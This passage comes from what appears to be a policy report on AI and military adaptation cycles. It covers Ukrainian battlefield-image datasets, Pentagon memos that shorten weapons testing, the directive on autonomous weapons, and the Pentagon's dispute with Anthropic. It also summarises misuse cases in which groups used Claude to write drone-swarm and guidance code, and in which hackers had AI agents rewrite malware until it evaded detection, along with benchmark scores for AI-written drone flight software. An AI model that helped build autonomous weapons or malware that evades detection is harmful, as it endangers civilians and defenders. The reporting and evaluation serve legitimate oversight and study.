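Ukraine has also begun to give companies the images they need to train targeting software. In January 2026 it opened Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on software from the American company Palantir and holds ordinary and thermal images of drones such as the Shahed. Companies can train, test and validate their own models there, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The first aim was to develop interceptors that could find and destroy drones by themselves. By June more than 100 companies were using the Dataroom, and the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* gave the wider goal as putting computer vision and AI on every front-line drone.

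On 12 March 2026 the government adopted Resolution 310, which opened a larger collection of battlefield data to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko called it an experimental project (Interfax-Ukraine, *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data*, 2026). Fedorov, then the defence minister, linked it directly to adaptation, saying Ukraine had to beat Russia "in every technological cycle" (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Ukraine is the first country in the world*).

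The collection, Avengers Labs, contains 5 million frames, mostly from the Delta system, with labels on tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Companies train their models on the ministry's platform, and the resolution forbids them to copy or extract the frames. According to Asters, the ministry reviews each application within 30 days and then signs an agreement that sets how long and where the company may use the platform. Ukrainian companies pay nothing for the rights. Foreign defence ministries can join under a treaty or an access agreement, but Russia and several other groups of states are excluded. Exports need a permit.

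Ukrainian companies gained access in August, and Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August. DroneXL (2026) describes the deal as an exchange, because Britain also cleared the missile maker MBDA to release classified information, which the UK government says covers British components of the SCALP long-range missile. Livingstone (2026) reported in September, in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, that the ministry anonymises the pictures and delays their release to protect soldiers, and that Britain has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. According to Janes, the first two British projects concern sensors made from fibre-optic cable and low-power chips for unmanned systems.

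The published checks apply to companies and to the platform. The ministry verifies that an applicant has no Russian owners or business in Russia and is not under sanctions. Large consulting firms audit the platform's security every year, according to a deputy minister's comments in Defense News. But neither Asters' summary of the resolution nor the ministry's announcements name anyone who checks a trained model before a company puts it into a weapon. The remaining safeguards are the company's own tests, the ordinary approval of the drone and whatever problems soldiers notice in use.

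*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists two of the most common uses for models trained on the collection. One is terminal guidance towards a target that an operator has picked. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that includes attacking, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Beskrestnov said a month later that Ukraine was not yet using such technology on a large scale, so the second use is probably more common among developers than at the front.

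The ministry also says that its own system, trained on the same pictures, detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. It gives no other performance figures and doesn't report false alarms, which matter most in a city. The labels it lists are all for military targets. A company that tested its model on similar footage could learn how well it finds a tank in a field near the front, but very little about how it would perform in a civilian setting such as a petrol station.

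## How the United States has tried to match wartime speed

Ukraine shortened its weapons trials while under daily Russian attack. The United States is not under attack at home, but its leaders cite the same war as a reason to approve and change weapons much faster. Most of the changes come from three public memos by Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, so outsiders can check what he removed and what he kept.

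### Small drones as ammunition

Hegseth signed the Department of Defense memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* on 10 July 2025. He wrote that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, that American units lacked the small armed drones they needed, and that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". The memo covers drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), including the FPV drones used on the Ukrainian front.

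A colonel or Navy captain can now let a unit buy, test and train with small drones, including laboratory prototypes and drones that soldiers build themselves. Hegseth also told the armed services to exempt small drones, with few exceptions, from airworthiness rules, which are meant to ensure that aircraft are safe to fly. He reasoned that small drones are more like munitions than expensive aircraft, so the services should treat them as cheap and replaceable.

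That is sensible for an unarmed drone over a training range, where a crash costs little, but an armed drone can do far more harm than its price suggests. Hegseth kept the boards that review requests to arm drones but gave them a deadline, as he did for several other steps.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Front-line troops modify a drone | 24 hours |
| Units update a drone's software | Hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a commander's approval |
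| Officials certify a battery | One week |
| Agencies answer a request to add a foreign or unfamiliar drone to the approved list | 14 days |
| Weapons boards answer a request to arm a small drone | 30 days |

The software rule removes more review than the 30-day limit does, since a board that isn't satisfied after 30 days can still refuse. A cybersecurity check can find a security hole but won't detect that a drone has become worse at telling a truck from a bus. Hegseth also wanted units to log data every day so that engineers could retrain the drones' AI models every night.

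Some limits remain. Drones that a colonel approves must stay off the Pentagon's networks, and colonels may test autonomous drones only if the drones are non-lethal and the tests take place in a controlled environment.

Hegseth copied the parts of the Ukrainian system that are easiest to copy, such as local purchasing and quick changes. But Ukrainian units also find out within days whether a change works against Russian jammers, while American units mostly have to learn from one another. Hegseth told the services to set up teams that develop defences against their own drones. This should help, but the teams can only guess what engineers in China, the main rival in the Pacific, would do. An American unit could therefore have a modification interval of one day and still know little about how its drones would perform against an enemy.

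The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has since built on the memo. It has asked manufacturers for more than 300,000 drones (U.S. Army, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*). In June 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems (Department of War, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). In November he issued guidance to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot drones down (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026). He had proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo of 2 December set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

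### Fewer people to oversee the tests

Six weeks before the drone memo, Hegseth cut the office that gives the Pentagon an independent view of whether its weapons work. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation approves the armed services' plans for testing major weapons under realistic conditions and assesses the results, though it does not usually run the tests itself.

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office had 94 staff before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said that an internal review had found functions that were redundant or that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He put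 the office's senior leaders on leave immediately and gave officials seven days to end its support contracts.

Congress asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. By then the cyber team had nine of its previous ten posts, but the land warfare team had only five of its previous 19.

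The office also oversaw fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributed the drop to several factors. Some remaining staff had to cover more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and told the auditors that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. When the support contract stopped, access to test data was disrupted for about two months.

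The staff also worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route, known as the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some tests. Their own office had lost posts, and they were describing a risk rather than a weapon that had failed. But the staffing figures and the shorter list are facts, and they make the warning credible.

The office's budget seems to have fallen further than its staff. A letter about the review that the U.S. Senate (2026) published in August cites a USNI News report of an 80 percent budget cut.

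Ukraine also dropped many of its official trials, but its soldiers use new weapons in combat within weeks and can refuse to reorder the ones that fail. Most American weapons don't get this second check. If testers miss a fault in a missile meant for a war in the Pacific, the fault may stay hidden until that war begins.

### Accidents with uncrewed boats and drones

Several American tests went wrong in 2025. Reuters reported in August on two accidents with uncrewed boats that the Navy was testing. In the earlier one, an uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers reached him, and he declined medical attention.

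A few weeks later, an uncrewed boat stalled off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second uncrewed boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea and its rival Saronic had each built one of the boats. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers, caused this accident and the earlier one. The Pentagon then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the boats.

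The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 on failures involving another company, Anduril. More than a dozen drone boats using its software had failed during a Navy exercise in May, and sailors warned of safety violations and a possible loss of life. A ground test that summer damaged an engine on its uncrewed jet, and an August test of its counter-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

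Anduril has a point, since people learn little from tests that never fail. Hegseth's drone memo can't have caused these accidents, because some happened before he signed it and it doesn't apply to boats. But the collision shows why checking each component separately is not enough. Each boat and each program may have worked by itself, but the combination could not handle an ordinary problem like a stalled boat in the way. The faster a military changes suppliers and software, the more new combinations it creates, and each of them needs its own test.

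### The 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which applies the same approach to AI across the military. He described military AI as a race and concluded that "speed wins". He told officials to measure "cycle time" and to release updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not define alignment. In AI research, the word means getting a system to do what its makers and users intend, which is the natural reading in an AI strategy. But officials also use it to mean agreement between offices, and the sentence appears in a paragraph about deployment speed and cycle times, so he may have meant something milder. Either way, he gave no estimate of the two risks and no example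 in which moving slowly had done more damage than imperfect alignment.

The comparison depends heavily on what the AI is for. A drone unit can lose its whole advantage through a month's delay if the enemy is about to jam its radios, while a clerk who uses last month's language model to summarise documents loses very little. Hegseth applied the same judgement to both, and also to AI agents that would help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks.

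His deadline for new models is similarly broad. He told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, though this doesn't oblige every unit to switch models each month. He also made meeting the deadline a primary criterion in choosing what to buy, so a supplier able to deliver in 30 days has an advantage over one that wants 60 days for military testing. A company's own pre-release tests are unlikely to cover classified data or an enemy trying to deceive the model.

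Hegseth also listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove, alongside slow contracting and hiring. A new board meets every month and can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy calls for measures of how fast the Pentagon deploys AI, how much its staff use it, how it affects missions, and whether models are "objective". It does not call for a measure of how often a model makes a serious mistake, although its classified annex may deal with this.

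Rules for software that AI helps to write followed in September 2026, as Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons predate all these memos. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

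The rules are strictest for weapons that select their own targets. A drone that follows a vehicle chosen by its operator is semi-autonomous, so it needs realistic testing but not approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials. A drone sent to find and attack any propane tank in an area would count as autonomous, because its operator chose a type of object and not a specific target. Most autonomous weapons need that approval before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The main exceptions are certain non-lethal weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast attacks and target equipment, not people.

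Three senior officials must agree at each stage. Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgement, limits where and for how long the weapon can attack, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they check that lawyers have completed their review, that somebody will monitor the weapon in use, and that tests have covered realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures.

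An approved weapon may need both approvals again if there are substantial changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures. Adaptation cycles keep changing at least the countermeasures. Suppose Blue, from the hypothetical jamming example, had fielded an autonomous drone and Red had begun to fool it with decoys. Blue's engineers would retrain the software, and the new version might differ enough to need both approvals again. If these took longer than Red needed to build a better decoy, Blue would always be fielding software trained against the previous one.

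Officials could avoid this by making the first approval broad enough to cover several rounds of changes. Before fielding a weapon, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly, so the directive was evidently written with later changes in mind. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

Smaller software changes, including those to semi-autonomous weapons, don't need a senior review, but testers must still confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features, using automated tools where possible. If engineers retrained an armed drone's camera guidance every night, as Hegseth's drone memo envisages, each new version would need a safety check. Automated tests might make that possible, but Hegseth cut the office that sets the standards for these tests and decides how much retesting a change requires.

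It is hard to know whether the senior review slows anyone down, because the Pentagon has not named the weapons involved or published how long a review takes. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A Pentagon expert said in August 2023 that the process had started.

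### The directive's status in December 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required it to review the directive every year after that (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The stated aim of the update was to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

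A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the danger that a rapid update posed to American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. Tan (2026), however, argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

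The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or changed its practice without saying so.

Some senators want to put parts of the directive into law so that the Pentagon can't change them alone. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. The rules would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill also refers to human judgement, but NOTUS points out that it doesn't explain what that would involve.

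### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's AI strategy also led to a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Hegseth wanted models without restrictions that "may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's existing Pentagon contract ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the company refused to remove its safeguards against them, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

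Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons on 26 February 2026. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said the best current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. On surveillance, he argued that the government can legally buy records of where Americans go and what they read online, that AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this.

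The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said the department would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The government later argued in court that a supplier with such objections might disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could not access a model once the military had deployed it on the military's own classified systems.

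If the Pentagon didn't want these uses, Anthropic's limits would have constrained it little in the short term. The Pentagon's stronger argument is that the government should decide the limits, because voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a commander can't easily plan around limits that a supplier interprets. Anthropic's best argument is that the rules the Pentagon pointed to were weaker than they sounded. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, and within months the president had ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it. Anthropic also doubted that its model was reliable enough to be trusted with a weapon, while the Pentagon doubted that Anthropic was a reliable supplier.

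At the end of February, Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the president told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers.

Anthropic won the first ruling. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded that the Pentagon had punished the company for its "arrogance" (Fortune, 2026, *Judge*). Her order blocked the label, the instruction to agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. It left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude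 and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

But in the second ruling, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's other designation, which keeps Anthropic out of military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, and Judge Henderson dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Neither court had to decide whether an AI model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

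On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

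The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude. The June presidential memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, and it caps waivers at one year. This gives other AI suppliers that want limits like Anthropic's a financial reason to drop them.

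## Commercial AI models used to develop weapon software

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but a small group in Russia tried to use Claude to build one. The main account is Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

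The use of commercial AI models to develop weapon software is the best public evidence of general-purpose AI entering the engineering stage of an adaptation cycle, when people work out what the enemy has changed and write software in response. Patt credited in-house programmers with helping units get better results from drones, and a model that writes weapon software could, in effect, give many more units such programmers.

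### A drone swarm on test boards

The Russian group called its project DronDoc or Serafim. Anthropic thinks the group was a small team of freelancers who did both civilian and military work, not a state body. They began in mid-May 2026, so they had at most three and a half months before Anthropic stopped them. They worked in Claude Code, a programming tool that writes and tests software and saves it in the user's own files.

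The group wanted a swarm of FPV drones that could choose and attack targets on their own. They used Claude to help write software to coordinate the drones, steer them to a target by camera and locate enemy drone pilots. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return. The group also trained an image-recognition program on combat footage from Ukraine to tell enemy from friendly targets. Its target categories included "person", and it classed Russian equipment as friendly.

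The group tested the software in simulation, loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, and set up small computers. Anthropic doesn't report that any drone flew with the software, let alone a swarm, so the autonomous attacks were still a design goal. Running a language model on a small drone is also hard because the drone has a limited payload, which the Kyiv Independent describes as a major barrier to autonomy in general.

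The group's backing is uncertain too. Its members claimed to have money from Russia's Defence Ministry, the National Technology Initiative and the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body for defence research. Anthropic could not verify this, and freelancers have reason to exaggerate their backing. The company did conclude that they had ties to a regional university and a research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) gives the same details but relies on Anthropic's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

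Anthropic found the project through its own investigation and banned the nine accounts it could link to the group, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. The company has since added filters to detect and block requests related to weapons.

The bans ended the group's access to Claude through those accounts, but the group presumably still has the code it saved. Banned users can also come back, as the operator of a service that resold access to Claude did within days in an unrelated case in the same report. Some developers don't depend on Claude. A Chinese developer of software for jamming and suppressing air defences, whose test scenario included 12 targets in Taiwan, also ran a model on his own network, where Anthropic couldn't switch it off.

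### Stolen drone software

Another Russian operation in the report went after drone makers. Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic considers the operation consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage.

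The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete set of development software for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts, and found details of an unannounced product.

Ukrainian researchers have to wait for a Geran to crash before they can dismantle it, but an army with stolen designs can start work before it meets the weapon, so its countermeasure time could be very short. The spies would have to pass what they learned to the engineers who build jammers and decoys, and Anthropic doesn't report that this happened. Spies stole weapon designs long before AI, but sorting through them now takes little human labour.

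Martin points out that Anthropic gave no overall figures on misuse, so readers cannot tell whether these cases are rare or just the ones the company chose to describe.

### Anthropic's flight-software test

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published the same day as the misuse report, describes tests of how well AI models can write drone software. Each model received a written task and a simulated small drone. It wrote flight software, launched the drone, reviewed the flight records and revised its code before the next launch.

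In the main test, the drone had to hit a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away that was already marked in the first camera picture, much as an operator picks a target and hands over to terminal guidance. Anthropic varied the vehicle's movement, visibility and surroundings across nine settings. Each model made five attempts at each setting, with 12 launches per attempt, or 540 launches per model. Four of the models were Anthropic's own, and the fifth was Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download.

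| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car in bright colours | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Car in drab colours | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around them. Small differences in the table mean little, because each model made only five separate attempts per setting. The scores also count the launches a model used to find its own mistakes, so the final version of its software probably did better than the average.

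Opus 5's 80 percent is in the same range as Bondar's estimate for real drones with terminal guidance, but the two aren't comparable because her estimate was for combat and Anthropic's figure is for a brightly coloured car parked in an empty field.

Models had similar trouble in a test of flying without reliable satellite navigation. All except Sonnet 5 could fly the route with a good signal. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 got about a third of its flights to within five metres of the destination, and no model succeeded in the hardest setting, which used false signals. In a third test, models had to drop a weight on a target. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were accurate almost every time when the target was still. With a weaving target and gusty wind, Opus 5 succeeded in 28 percent of flights, and no other model succeeded in more than 7 percent.

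The models did worst when the simulated enemy tried to stop the drone, for example by hiding, dodging or falsifying the satellite signal. Adaptation cycles produce these conditions. In September 2026, the best of these models could write a decent first version of guidance software but had great difficulty dealing with enemy countermeasures.

This may not last. In Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said models had been noticeably worse at improving drone and missile software a year earlier.

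### How far to trust the results

The tests took place entirely in simulation, which Anthropic calls a clear limitation. The camera pictures were much simpler than real ones, which made the task easier, but camouflage was also easier to achieve in the simulator, and real drones often carry better cameras. Anthropic argues that its results are a floor, because the models worked without the internet or an engineer to point out mistakes. That argument is reasonable for writing code but less so for the whole weapon, since an engineer can't correct a flaw that appears only in a real drone.

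Anthropic also didn't measure how much the models help people, which would require comparing teams with and without them. In its weapons-development cases, the users already had expertise and access to hardware, so without Claude they might still have written the same software, but more slowly.

Anthropic was testing its own products and had several interests in the outcome. WDBO, an American broadcaster, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn and that the misuse report came two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. A high score makes Anthropic's models look capable, and a warning about downloadable models reflects badly on competitors. The company also used the results to argue for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips. But it admitted, against its commercial interest, that its filters had let through some of the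 Yemeni group's requests. No outside group seems to have repeated the tests.

Independent research on AI-written drone software mostly concerns civilian tasks. *PEACE* (2026) finds that most systems in which a language model plans a drone's mission either produce code that people must recheck for every mission or consult the model at every step, which slows the drone's reactions. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026) uses a model to write drone code and reports that a common simulator can't reproduce real conditions well enough. Neither paper measures how much time AI saves in developing a weapon, and public evidence on that question seems limited to individual cases.

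### Which stages AI can shorten

The clearest example of AI speeding up a whole adaptation cycle involves malware. The hackers who stole the drone software had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malicious programs. When a program was detected, the agents rewrote it until it passed. Hackers have always had to spend time making such changes, and Anthropic warns that they may now be able to make them faster than defenders can respond. Software can do nearly all of this work because, unlike drone development, it doesn't depend on factories, crew training or weather.

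A drone's cycle has many other steps. The table gives a rough estimate of what AI could do for each, based on the cases Anthropic described.

| Stage | What people have used Claude for | Time AI could save |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the enemy changed | Operations to steal and study drone software | A lot, if the change is in software |
| Writing software and testing it in simulation | Guidance and coordination code | Most of it |
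| Preparing documents for approval | A Chinese torpedo-defence proposal of over 200 pages | Some, though officials still have to read it |
| Getting parts and building drones | Finding suppliers and drafting enquiries | Little |
| Field trials | Working out why a rocket test failed | Little |
| Training crews | No reported case | Little |

AI would help most with changes that are almost entirely code, such as the Ukrainian software that protected control links from jamming. Even there, it may save less time than it seems, because engineers were already reusing a lot of code. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian engineers speed up development with open-source software and existing image-recognition models.

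AI would have made almost no difference to the spread of fibre-optic drones. Even if it had eliminated the week Ukrainians spent copying the design, it would have saved less than 1 percent of the time they needed to field the drones in large numbers.

Even drones whose main novelty is software take a long time to reach the front. Russian developers first tested the Tyuvik, a small attack drone that homes in on a target chosen by its operator, in June 2024. They announced the start of mass production 11 months later, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ukrainian developers began working on AI guidance in mid-2023, but it was only beginning to shape the battlefield in May 2026, according to Trench Art (2026). Nobody has published how much of this time went into programming.

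An AI model can't manufacture the semiconductors, motors and sensors that RUSI (2025) treats as the critical components of small drones, but it can help a buyer find them. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look for ways around European export controls on goods that included German magnetometers, the same general type of sensor that Ukrainian researchers found in a Geran drone. He claimed that they were for civilian medical work, and the order may have had nothing to do with drones.

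Field trials are probably the hardest stage to shorten. The Yemeni group's test of a guided rocket appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Claude may have saved them days of analysis, but they still needed to launch another rocket to test the explanation. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

Crews also have to learn to use whatever the engineers produce. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability. The figure appears in an argument for more drone training, and "up to" means the actual share could be much lower. Guidance software on the drone could reduce the skill a pilot needs, but faster programming doesn't by itself train crews.

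The time AI saves therefore depends mostly on how much of a cycle is programming and analysis. Suppose a countermeasure to a changed Geran takes five months, the midpoint of the Ukrainian researchers' estimate. If half of that time is programming and analysis, and AI makes this work five times faster, the countermeasure would take three months, about as long as Russia takes between modifications. If programming and analysis were only a tenth of the time, the same AI would save less than two weeks. Both shares are guesses, and Russian engineers could also use AI to modify their drones faster.

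Adaptation cycles may also have shortened a great deal before AI could write such software well. The Strategist gives unsourced figures showing that the service life of new battlefield technology fell steeply from 2022 to early 2025, with five or six months in 2023 and three to four in 2024. If these figures are even roughly right, most of the change came before the improvement in models that Klein described.

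## Do short cycles favour the attacker?

Both sides in a war can use AI to change their weapons faster, so it matters whether speed helps attackers more than defenders. Political scientists call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. Robert Jervis made the idea central to the study of war in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, the problem that steps a state takes to protect itself frighten its neighbours. He argued that when attacking is easy, states have more to fear from one another and more reason to strike early. Van Evera argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) that war is far more likely when conquest is easy.

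Some scholars measure the offense-defense balance in money. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. But the ratio depends on what the attacker wants to do. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) therefore defines a separate balance for each objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. Hitting a refinery with drones and capturing the town next to it can have very different balances, even in the same week.

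They also show that the balance can shift when both sides spend more on the same weapons. In their model of an invasion, a front has 10 points, and at most one unit of troops can be useful at each. The defender spreads its troops evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker concentrates its troops at one point but loses two soldiers for every defender there.

| Units on each side | Attacking units that break through |
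|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

Small armies leave gaps, and a somewhat larger attacker can exploit them better. Eventually the defender has enough troops everywhere, and the attacker can't break through.

Missile defence doesn't seem to work this way. If each interceptor stops its missile 80 percent of the time, 100 missiles against 100 interceptors produce 20 hits, and 1,000 against 1,000 produce 200. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive drones might do better than interceptor missiles because they could hover around a target and fight several attackers in turn. An interceptor drone that destroys itself when it hits is more like an interceptor missile.

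### Skill and concealment

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, thinks people overestimate the importance of weapons. In *Military Power* (2004), he attributed success in modern land battles to what he called the modern system, which includes cover, concealment, dispersion, and small units that manoeuvre independently while artillery suppresses the enemy. Armies that master it are much less vulnerable to even the newest weapons. A drone could therefore give an attacker a large advantage over an army that hasn't mastered the system and almost none over one that has.

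Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) extended this argument to the air in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They describe air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding. A radar has to transmit to find aircraft, which reveals its position, while an aircraft has very little to hide behind. They studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and concluded that drones were unlikely to shift the balance towards the attacker, rescue weak armies or make close combat obsolete. The outcomes depended on each side's skill, jamming and air defences. A related article, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, criticises most scholars for assuming, without checking, that new technologies help attackers.

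Calcara and colleagues studied only large drones such as the Bayraktar TB2, whose brief fame in Ukraine fits their argument well. Small drones are a harder test of that argument. They are extremely vulnerable to jamming, as the researchers would expect, but FPV drones are so cheap that an army can lose most of them and still come out ahead. Zagorodnyuk says drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's personnel and cause more than 80 percent of enemy casualties.

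Drones have also helped the weaker side more than the theory suggests, most clearly at sea. Ukraine had almost no navy left by March 2022. Kasapoğlu estimates in the Hudson Institute report *Ukraine's Drone War* that Ukraine has since destroyed or damaged roughly 30 percent of the naval forces centred on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine's uncrewed boats caused much of that damage.

The prediction about close combat has held up. Ryan, writing for CSIS after a visit in October 2025, found that Ukrainian brigades typically had one or two drone battalions but still kept three to five infantry battalions, because drones can't hold ground. He also thought Russia had just overtaken Ukraine in drone innovation, partly because its Rubicon units standardised their procedures and shared lessons quickly. The Institute for the Study of War later reported that Russia needed to expand Rubicon but lacked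 the skilled people to do it, as Biddle's argument would lead us to expect.

The evidence doesn't entirely support either camp. *The drone revolution?* similarly criticises the debate for leaving little room between believers and sceptics.

### How long a new version goes unanswered

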